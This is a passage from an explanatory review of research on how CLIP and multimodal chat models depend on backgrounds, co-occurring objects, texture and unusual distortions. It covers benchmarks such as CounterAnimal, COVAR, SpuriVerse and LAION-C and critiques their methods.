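The pasted objects were small and randomly placed regardless of PMI, so blocking part of the main object is unlikely to explain the gap. It is less clear whether low-PMI objects lowered accuracy or high-PMI ones raised it, because the 10-point gap is between the two PMI extremes, not between either extreme and the unedited photographs. Either way, CLIP's answer depended on an object other than the one it had to name.

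Fine-tuning on edited photographs reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs but barely changed it on the generated pictures. The model seems to have learned to handle pasted objects without becoming less dependent on familiar combinations of objects in general.

Qu and Xie found the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal chat model built on a CLIP image encoder. For each question about an image, they averaged the PMI of the word pairs in the question and its correct answer. With an encoder trained on LAION-400M, the gap between high and low PMI was 15 points both on questions about text in images and on general open-ended questions. When the right answer was "yes", the model was also more likely to say so if the words in the question often appeared together. This evidence is weaker than that from the pasting experiment, because questions with unusual word pairs may be harder for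 other reasons, and LLaVA's language model has learned from word pairs too.

### Why retrieval and classification can disagree

Qu and Xie present their study as extending the work of Wiedemer and colleagues rather than refuting it. Wiedemer and colleagues tested CLIP on retrieval, where the caption usually names both objects, so the second object helps the model find the right photograph. Qu and Xie tested it on classification, where the prompts name only ImageNet classes, so the second object is a distraction unless it is associated with the right class. A model that detects every object in a picture and also associates objects with others that often appear with them could do well at retrieval and still make more mistakes in classification.

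The two studies also used different kinds of pictures. Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs, so even their new combinations were ones that people had come across, whereas Qu and Xie's pairs included butter melting on a music speaker. A combination can be missing from the training data because its objects are rare, while a very low PMI means that the words occur together much less often than expected from their individual frequencies. Qu and Xie also used stricter scoring, which required the model to rank the right class first among 1,000.

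Qu and Xie's results give some support to the correlation account, since changing what appeared alongside an object changed how accurately CLIP recognized it. But the 14-point gap was about 30% in relative terms, so CLIP kept most of its accuracy even with the least likely combinations. CLIP seems to recognize many objects without the things they usually appear with, and to do better when those things are present.

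## Tests that move objects out of their usual surroundings

Qu and Xie changed CLIP's answers by adding a small object to a photograph. Most of the spurious features that worry researchers are much larger and fill the background, as snow does behind a polar bear. Several groups have tested CLIP on animals and objects in front of unusual backgrounds. Accuracy falls in all of these tests, but the researchers disagree about how much of the loss the background causes.

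### Birds on land and water

Waterbirds, a test that predates CLIP, consists of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. A model must classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. Most waterbirds in the training images are on water, so ordinary classifiers learn to rely on the water and make mistakes when a waterbird is on land. Researchers divide the test images into four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background, and report the lowest of the four accuracies, called worst-group accuracy.

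If zero-shot CLIP relies on water backgrounds to classify birds, it learned to do so from web data. Its early scores on Waterbirds were well above chance. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports worst-group accuracies of 72.9% for OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and 83.6% for a larger version. ResNet-50 classifiers trained on Waterbirds with methods meant to counter the correlation between bird and background reached about 90%.

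Rubinstein and colleagues also cut each picture into segments, placed one segment on a plain gray background and had CLIP classify the resulting image. Worst-group accuracy for the larger model rose to 96.0%. But for this score they used whichever segment led CLIP to assign the correct label the highest probability, which in a two-label test amounts to giving the model several tries. When they chose the segment without using the label, accuracy was 86.8%, only 3 points higher than for the whole picture.

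Waterbirds covers only one pair of backgrounds, and its designers intended it for classifiers trained on Waterbirds itself. Wang and colleagues instead used a CLIP model's mistakes to find backgrounds that lower CLIP's accuracy.

### How CounterAnimal selects its photographs

Wang and colleagues built their test, CounterAnimal, from photographs on iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife observations. They searched for animals on ImageNet's list of classes and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They manually removed photographs that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, or in which the animal was mostly hidden or did not fill most of the frame. They also left out photographs whose background was hard to name, and gave the rest one of 14 background labels, such as water, snow, grass, tree or sky.

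In the last step, the researchers used a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M with a ViT-B/32 image encoder. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into square patches. B is the network's size (the smallest here, followed by L, H, G and bigG), and 32 is the width of a patch in pixels. The researchers measured the model's accuracy on each background, with all 1,000 ImageNet names as possible answers, and kept a class if changing the background changed accuracy by more than 5 points. For each class, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

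The finished test has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. These are some of the selecting model's results:

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

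Some of these groups differ in more than their background. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is sitting with its wings folded. A hand may cover part of a beetle. The polar bear comparison isolates the background better, since a bear can stand the same way on snow and on grass.

### Scores of other models

For the model used for selection, average accuracy across the 45 classes fell from 67.1% in the easy group to 37.0% in the hard group. Every other CLIP model in the main comparison was also less accurate in the hard group. Accuracy for the largest, ViT-bigG/14, fell from 87.6% to 77.0%.

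Wang and colleagues conclude from these drops that larger CLIP models lose less, that more training data does not reliably help, and that carefully filtered data does. For the ViT-B/16 design, going from LAION-400M to a collection five times as large reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points, while OpenAI's model, trained on 400 million pairs, lost 16.5. A ViT-L/14 model lost 16.0 points when trained on LAION's 2 billion pairs, but 9.4 when trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered web collection.

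A drop in points can be misleading, because an accurate model has fewer mistakes to make in either group. Comparing the odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of correct answers for every wrong one, partly corrects for this. For the selecting model, the odds fall from 2.04 in the easy group to 0.59 in the hard group:

$$\frac{67.13/32.87}{36.95/63.05}\approx\frac{2.04}{0.59}\approx 3.5$$

The last column of the table gives the same ratio for other models. It uses average accuracies, so it is only a rough guide.

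| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (selecting model) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 3.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 | 2.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |
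| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 2.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.9 |

Apart from the two ViT-B/32 models, the ratios are much closer together than the drops. Larger models and filtered data clearly raise accuracy on both kinds of background. There is weaker evidence that they make a model less sensitive to the change of background, although the researchers say their conclusions hold when they use effective robustness.

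Networks trained only on ImageNet (bottom rows) lost less accuracy than many CLIP models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet networks are more robust to CounterAnimal's backgrounds, and support this with a theorem about a simplified version of CLIP. But the two kinds of model differ little when their accuracy on the easy photographs is similar. ResNet-50 scored 81.4% on the easy photographs and 66.1% on the hard ones, while the CLIP ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-2B scored 82.2% and 66.3%. From easy to hard photographs, the odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of 1.9 to 2.3 across all 15 ImageNet networks, and by 2.0 to 2.5 for CLIP models other than ViT-B/32.

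Even so, CLIP has no advantage on CounterAnimal, whereas on tests such as ImageNet-R it was far ahead of an ImageNet model with the same reference accuracy. Whatever makes CLIP good at recognizing drawings does not seem to help it when an object's surroundings change.

### Choosing photographs by a model's mistakes

CounterAnimal's selection method exaggerates the gap. Suppose a model recognizes a class of animal 70% of the time against any background. With 150 photographs for each of four backgrounds, chance alone would put the best and worst backgrounds about 8 points apart on average. The class would usually pass the 5-point threshold, and a set of many such classes would show a gap even though the background had no effect.

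Chance cannot explain a gap of 30 points, but part of it is specific to the model used for selection and its prompt. CLIP models of the same design trained on other data lost about 24 points. Replacing the single prompt with an average of 80 prompts reduced the selecting model's drop from 30.2 to 23.5 points.

Testing other models only partly solves the problem, because a gap that appears in every model can come from harder photographs as well as from a shared reliance on backgrounds. If the photographs on one background happen to be blurrier or show younger animals, the model used for selection will do badly on them, and so will most other models.

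Wang and colleagues checked the effect of selection by repeating the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 instead of the CLIP model. The resulting second test had different backgrounds for many classes.

| Model | Drop on photographs selected with CLIP | Drop on photographs selected with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
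| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |

Each model used to select photographs did worst on its own test, as expected. The ImageNet ViT-B/16 also lost far more accuracy on the second test, although it wasn't used to select the photographs, so networks trained on ImageNet seem to share some weaknesses. Most CLIP models lost similar amounts on both tests. CounterAnimal therefore doesn't show that ImageNet models handle backgrounds better in general, because the ranking depends on which model was used to select the photographs.

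The researchers also looked for a cause in the web data. They searched LAION's largest collection for each animal's name, took the 100 closest images and counted the backgrounds by hand, leaving out cartoons and unclear pictures. They found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass, and 30 ostriches on bare ground and none in water. The hard background was rarer for most animals, but arctic foxes appeared on grass 26 times and on snow 23 times. The counts are small, but they suggest that many of the animals rarely appear on their hard backgrounds in CLIP's training data. This fits both the coverage and the correlation accounts.

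### How much of the gap comes from the background

*Concept Regions Matter* tries to answer this by finding the part of the picture behind each of CLIP's mistakes. The method groups similar patches of an image, such as those covering the water or the bird, and blocks one group at a time inside the network. If $t$ is the vector of the prompt for the class CLIP chose, $v$ is the image's normal vector and $v_k$ is its vector with group $k$ blocked, the importance of the group is

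$$\Delta_k=\cos(v,t)-\cos(v_k,t)$$

A large value means that CLIP's answer depended on that region. The researchers mapped these values and compared the map with object outlines produced by a separate program. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the map overlapped mainly with the background.

The model they tested, a CLIP ViT-B/16, misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background-driven share was nearly the same in both groups, at 6.23% and 7.26%. These must be shares of the mistakes and not of all photographs, because the same analysis puts 60.4% of CounterAnimal's errors down to confusion between similar-looking classes, which is more than the total error rate. As shares of all photographs, background-driven mistakes make up

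$$0.321\times 6.23\%\approx 2.0\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.466\times 7.26\%\approx 3.4\%$$

Errors attributed to the background rise by 1.4 points between the groups, while the total error rate rises by 14.5 points. On this measure, the background explains about a tenth of the gap.

The true share is probably larger, because the method analyzes mistakes, while a helpful background mainly produces correct answers. In one of the researchers' examples, CLIP recognized a water ouzel, a bird of mountain streams, from the surrounding water. If water helps CLIP with many easy photographs and is missing from the hard ones, the gap grows without any mistake that points to the background.

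The background can also determine which of two similar animals a model picks, such as a polar bear or an arctic fox, even when most of the evidence comes from the animal itself. The map for the chosen class would still highlight the animal, and the mistake would count as confusion between similar classes.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the background's effect more directly by removing it. They cut the animals out of CounterAnimal's photographs, placed them on a gray background and enlarged them to fill the frame. For a CLIP ViT-L/14 model, the accuracy gap between the easy and hard groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, or to 8.8 when they chose the segment without using the correct label. About 40% of the gap disappeared with the background, but the animals in the hard group were still harder to recognize.

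This result is better evidence than the maps because it shows how CLIP's answers change when the background is gone. But enlarging the animals could help more in one group than in the other, and cutting them out removes whatever the program wrongly labeled as background. In a second version, Rubinstein and colleagues used AlphaCLIP, which receives the whole picture along with a mask marking the region to focus on. Its gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but this does not show that the background was harmless, because AlphaCLIP still receives it.

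A reasonable reading is that unusual backgrounds lower CLIP's accuracy on these photographs by about 6 points, and that poses, viewpoints and other differences account for the rest of the drop. This effect is real but much smaller than the 30-point drop for the model used to select the test.

### The same object in twenty places

A test can avoid comparing different animals in different poses by editing one photograph into several settings. *Concept Regions Matter* does this with COVAR, a dataset built from 50 photographs of each of 33 ImageNet classes, from African elephants and slugs to dishwashers and submarines. An image-editing model, Emu2, placed every object in 20 settings, including a living room, a desert, a calm ocean and a railway track. It was instructed to change the background and leave the object intact.

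On the resulting 33,000 images, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate than on the original photographs. Its accuracy hardly fell for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. The size of the drop also depended on the model. For barn spiders, accuracy fell by about 20 points with ViT-B/16 and about 80 with ViT-B/32, which divides images into larger patches.

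Some of CLIP's mistakes clearly reflect the background. Across all the pictures with a railway track, its most common answers included "locomotive" and "bullet train", even though most of the objects were something else. It also called one barn spider on a beach a crab. We would expect errors of this kind if CLIP relies on correlations between objects and backgrounds. Unfamiliarity with spiders on beaches would also lower accuracy, but it would not explain why the wrong answer is a beach animal.

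Background-driven errors are still a minority. Judging by the region maps, the background accounts for 15.6% of the errors on the edited pictures, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal. The model was wrong on 47.8% of the edited pictures, so it made background-driven errors on about 7.5% of all edited pictures. Even if it made none of these errors on the original photographs, they would explain less than a third of the 23.8-point drop, though the maps probably undercount them here as well.

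Background matters much more when the object is small. The researchers also extended the scenery around each object so that it filled less of the picture. The same model's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of its errors caused by the background rose to 33.9%. CounterAnimal includes only photographs in which the animal fills most of the frame, so its results may understate how often backgrounds mislead CLIP in ordinary pictures.

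Across the 18 models, accuracy on the images with edited backgrounds ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but the share of mistakes driven by the background did not shrink consistently. The paper concludes that models trained on filtered data rely less on backgrounds, but its figures are mixed. The share was 15.7% for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B and 16.9% for one trained on LAION-2B. However, it was 23.6% for a ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp-1B and only 14.0% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which works on slightly smaller images.

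### What the editing itself may contribute

The 23.8-point drop compares edited pictures with untouched photographs, so it includes the effect of any damage from the editing. Emu2 may smooth an animal's skin, change the light on it or leave an unnatural edge, even when instructed to preserve the animal. These changes can easily remove the fine markings that CLIP needs to tell an alligator lizard from other lizards. Such damage would cause many confusions between similar classes, which are the most common errors on COVAR. It would also reduce accuracy more for lizards and slugs than for warplanes.

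The classes with almost no drop show that editing does not always reduce accuracy, but not how much it contributed to the drops in other classes. A simple control would be to edit each object into its usual setting. If accuracy fell as much for zebras edited into a savanna as for zebras edited into a kitchen, the editing would be the cause. COVAR's edited pictures would allow this comparison for some classes, since several of its settings are normal for them, such as the savanna for zebras and the railway track for locomotives. However, the published averages combine all 20 settings.

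Comparisons among edited pictures are safer for the same reason. A general loss of quality does not easily explain the railway-track answers, since blurred fur does not look like a train. Qu and Xie's pasting experiment also kept the main object in a real photograph, and CLIP's accuracy still depended on the added object.

### Multimodal chat models

Chat models could avoid some of these mistakes by reasoning about the picture, or they could make new ones because of their language training. Wang and colleagues tested two early chat models on CounterAnimal, with 20 possible answers per picture. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on easy photographs to 39.7% on hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. Both drops are smaller than those of most CLIP models, but both chat models had such low accuracy on easy photographs that there was less room for it to fall.

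In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of misleading cues. They took 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks, and GPT-4o answered 11,225 incorrectly. They then used GPT-4o to judge which mistakes came from a spurious cue and to name the cue. This left 1,717 questions, and human reviewers kept 194. In one example, a person with an umbrella could lead a model to answer that it is raining even though the sun is visible.

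To check each cue, the researchers had an image generator make ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question if at least one of three chat models scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the cue. This left 124 patterns, each with one real picture and ten generated ones.

A cue with no effect can pass this check by chance, because a 30-point difference is only three pictures out of ten. If a model was right half the time, chance would produce such a difference for about 13% of these cues. With three independent models, about 35% of such cues would pass. Of the 194 candidates, 124 (64%) passed, so most of the patterns are probably real, but some may not be.

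The patterns also include more than spurious features in the narrow sense. Of these patterns, 33.1% involve objects that often appear together, and 37.1% involve a model focusing on the most prominent thing in the picture. A few are simple mix-ups, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person.

All 15 chat models scored below random guessing (40.7%) on the real pictures. The table shows eight of them, along with their scores on a random sample of ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

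| Model | Real misleading pictures | Generated misleading pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 15.3% | 31.5% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

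GPT-4o's score on the real pictures means little because the researchers chose them from its mistakes. This selection also biases the other models' scores, though less, because a question that GPT-4o got wrong may be ambiguous or just difficult. The generated pictures are a fairer test for models that weren't used in the filtering. Even on those pictures, no model did much better than chance, so models that weren't used to choose the questions must also have tended to pick the misleading answer. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

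Yang and colleagues warned three models in the prompt that the picture might contain spurious features and asked them to describe these features before answering. GPT-4o's accuracy on the real pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model's rose from 37.9% to 51.6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by only about 2 points. Without the warning, the models had apparently failed to use some of the evidence they could see for the right answer.

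Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained two models on some of the patterns and tested them on others. The table gives accuracy on real pictures of the unseen patterns, then on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, unseen patterns | Qwen, ordinary | Llama, unseen patterns | Llama, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Real misleading pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
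| Generated misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring dominant cues and using the whole scene, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because models normally depend on such cues. But the models may instead have learned to avoid the most tempting answer, which was nearly always wrong in the training questions. That would also improve accuracy on new misleading pictures and reduce it on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is usually right. Testing the fine-tuned models on the generated pictures without the misleading cue would help distinguish the two explanations. The test of unseen patterns is also small, with only about 25 questions (a fifth of the 124 patterns).

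More recent chat models make related mistakes with backgrounds. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines CLIP and three chat models, including Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5. The chat models have to say whether a given object is in a picture. One of the paper's methods divides the pictures by whether they contain the object and whether they contain a background that usually goes with it. The pictures with the background but without the object are the most informative, because if a model says there is a toaster in a kitchen that has none, the answer cannot come from the toaster's features.

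The researchers then used unlearning to make the models less likely to report objects from the background alone, while training them to keep recognizing objects that were present. The researchers report that the models named fewer objects that were absent, made fewer errors from spurious cues, and performed as well or better overall in most tests. Some of that improvement could come from the models answering "no" more often, though the pictures that do contain the object are meant to prevent this.

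For the chat models, this training changed only the language model and the part that passes image features to it, not the image encoder. Some of a chat model's reliance on backgrounds can therefore be corrected without changing the encoder, so the model's mistakes about backgrounds do not directly measure what its encoder has learned.

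## Tests with conflicting textures and unfamiliar distortions

Photographing a polar bear on grass changes the background but not the bear. Other tests give an object the texture of something else, or distort the whole picture in ways that are rare on the web. These tests can reveal which features of an object a model uses, and how well it handles pictures that probably resemble little in its training data.

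### Shape bias

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another. Their cue-conflict test has 1,280 images from 16 classes. Researchers usually leave out the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same class.

If a model calls the picture a cat, it has followed the shape, and if it calls it an elephant, it has followed the texture. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

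$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a model names the shape's class for 600 of the 1,200 images, the texture's class for 400 and something else for 200. Its shape bias is 600/1,000, or 60%. The 200 other answers don't affect the score, although they lower the model's accuracy on the test to 83%.

People have a shape bias of 96%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Texture isn't a spurious feature in the way that snow is, because elephants really do have wrinkled skin. But a model that depends on texture should do badly on drawings, which have little of it.

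### What makes CLIP prefer shape

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, measured the shape bias of several CLIP models and many chat models built on CLIP-type encoders. The last two columns of the table are derived from their figures for shape bias and accuracy.

| Model | Shape bias | Images classified by shape | Images classified by texture |
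|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (high resolution) | 59.8% | 50% | 34% |
| The same model after fine-tuning on ImageNet | 32.1% | 27% | 56% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 15% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 22.3% | 15% | 52% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet | 45.4% | 29% | 35% |

OpenAI trained both CLIP models on the same captioned images, yet the ResNet version had as strong a texture bias as an ordinary ImageNet network. Web data and captions are therefore not enough to produce a shape bias. The type of network seems to matter more, since the vision transformer in the bottom row had a fairly high shape bias without captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in encoders trained with guidance from language, though on a small cue-conflict set. Language may push encoders of some designs towards shape,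 but evidently not all.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet nearly halved CLIP's shape bias. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the model switched from shape answers to texture answers on roughly a quarter of the images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 84 CLIP models that also found fine-tuning could reduce shape bias. A similar loss of shape bias may be one reason CLIP did worse on drawings after OpenAI's researchers adapted it to ImageNet, though they changed only the classifier on top of the encoder.

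### Chat models and their image encoders

Nineteen chat models followed the instructions for a multiple-choice version of the test. Their shape bias averaged a little over 61%. It ranged from 47.9% for GPT-4V, which refused to answer about a tenth of the questions, to 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP. Asking for a short description of the picture instead gave similar results.

Gavrikov and colleagues emphasize that most of these models had a stronger shape bias than CLIP ViT-L/14. Compared with their own encoders, however, five of 11 chat models had a higher shape bias and six had a lower one. Only four of these differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and the largest were +7.4 and −9.5 points. Adding a language model to an encoder can change the shape bias, but not in a consistent direction.

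The chat models and their encoders often made mistakes on different pictures, so the chat models were not simply repeating their encoders' answers. The chat models also tended to rely on one cue. In three models whose answer probabilities the researchers could inspect, nearly all the probability went to a single option. For one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most likely options on only 17.7% of the images.

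### Steering the answer with a prompt

The wording of a question can affect how much a chat model relies on shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture" in a picture, then had a language model search for more effective prompts, using the test scores as feedback. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68% with a neutral question. With other prompts, the figure ranged from 49% to 72%, with little change in accuracy. Because the search used the test images, the results don't show how well the prompts would work on other pictures.

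With the neutral question, InternVL named one of the two cues on about 1,070 of the 1,200 images. If that total stayed the same with the texture prompt, the drop from 68% to 49% amounts to about 200 images.

Only the language model receives the prompt, so for many of those 200 or so pictures, the image encoder's output must have contained enough information to identify both the cat and the elephant. A model that answers by either shape or texture may still have represented the other. This counts against a version of the invariance account in which the image features themselves ignore texture, though the model could still learn to give texture little weight when it chooses an answer.

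When no prompt changed the answer for a picture, we can't tell whether the encoder lost the other cue or the language model didn't use it. People also find it hard to switch cues. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to identify the texture and ignore the shape, the participants' shape bias fell from 96% to only about 70%.

Changing the image had a much larger effect than changing the prompt. Adding noise, which hides fine texture, raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias to 89.5%. Cutting the image into small patches and shuffling them lowered it to 8.4%. The model can evidently use either shape or texture when the other is damaged, so a single shape-bias score is a poor predictor of its behavior on a new kind of image.

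### Problems with the cue-conflict test

Another problem with the score is that it reflects only the ratio of shape to texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise just because a model has become worse at recognizing textures. When CLIP's score fell after fine-tuning, texture answers increased as shape answers decreased, so the drop was not just the result of worse shape recognition.

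A more serious problem is that style transfer doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly. In some images an elephant texture hides the keyboard underneath, while in others the supposed texture still shows parts of an object. When Kim and colleagues had 88 people classify the images, participants' agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Texture in the background also affects the results. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing it raised ordinary models' shape bias about as much as training on stylized images did.

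Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. Each image shows only one cue, and the score depends on how high the model ranks the correct class among all its possible answers. On this test, an ImageNet ResNet-50 had almost no bias toward either cue, whereas three openly released CLIP models were biased toward shape. Three DINOv2 models, which were trained on images without captions, were also biased toward shape.

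The new test measures something slightly different because it never makes a model choose between two cues. A model can also score higher on shape because hourglasses are easier to recognize than strawberries. The researchers added an ImageNet-trained classifier to each CLIP encoder, so their results may not apply to zero-shot CLIP. Still, both tests suggest that many large models use shape more than older networks do, though neither clearly shows that captions are the reason.

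The coverage and invariance accounts can explain a preference for shape equally well. Web collections contain millions of drawings and logos with little texture, so a model trained on these collections would have to use shape to match such images to their captions. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers need to test models on distortions that are missing from the training data.

### Six artificial distortions

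The standard test of distorted photographs, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise, weather effects and compression damage to ImageNet pictures. All of these are common on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions that they expected to be rare even there:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar color.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
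- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates its color channels.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternating squares lighter and darker.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

The researchers applied every distortion at five intensity levels to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and tool, producing 131,040 test images. They tested 58 models, and 19 people classified 11,400 images in a darkened laboratory. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class.

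### How new the distortions are

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that their distortions are newer to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's. They easily found LAION images that resembled ImageNet-C's, and models scored lower on LAION-C. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections by the image vectors that a network computes for them. If the vectors have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the distance is

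$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

The result is hard to interpret because the vectors came from a CLIP encoder. If CLIP were invariant to a distortion, the distance would be small even if LAION contained no such images. A distortion that destroys the object could produce a large distance even if it were common in LAION. The distance therefore depends on both how rare a distortion is and how much it disturbs CLIP, and the test is supposed to measure the second.

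FID also compares whole collections, so it can miss a small group of relevant images. A set of only sketches could be far from LAION on average, even though LAION contains millions of renditions. The same could be true of mosaics and glitched pictures, since photo mosaics and glitch art both existed before LAION-C. Models' low scores are not good evidence of novelty either, since a distortion can be hard simply because it hides the object.

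The distortions are probably much rarer than blur or noise, especially at the highest intensities. Searching LAION directly for mosaics, glitch art and checkerboard patterns would give better evidence than the distance.

### Models compared with people

The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensity levels. Random guessing would score about 6%. The two EVA models had the highest overall scores in the published results.

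| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA | EVA-02 | CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 49.8% | 45.4% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 68.2% | 65.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 55.4% | 54.2% |
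| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 22.4% | 36.5% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 57.8% | 54.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers, whereas people easily beat models a few years earlier. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%. But the models' overall lead comes from the last three distortions. On the first three, the best person averaged 64.0% and EVA-02 averaged 63.3%, so a different choice of distortions could have reversed the overall ranking.

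The "best person" scores also come from several people, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions. Each score is the highest among about six people, who had little practice and only a few seconds per picture. People with more time might do better. The models are no longer current, and newer ones may score higher.

The EVA models are weak evidence about learning from captions because their developers pretrained them with masked image modeling, in which a network fills in hidden parts of an image. Li and colleagues suggest that this training may have prepared such models for partly covered objects. If so, the geometric shapes and stickers were more familiar to them than the odd-looking pictures suggest.

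### Whether models recognize objects as people do

A model can equal human accuracy and still make different mistakes. Li and colleagues compared the mistakes with a measure called error consistency. If $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

For example, two observers who are each right 60% of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of pictures. If they agree on 67%, $\kappa$ is 0.15/0.48, or about 0.31. On LAION-C, no model had a consistency with people much above 0.45, and the more accurate recent models were no more like people than older ones.

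This comparison lacks a human ceiling because each picture had only one human answer, so the researchers could not measure how consistent two people's answers would be. On the hardest pictures, where people may just be guessing, even two people's answers would not be very consistent.
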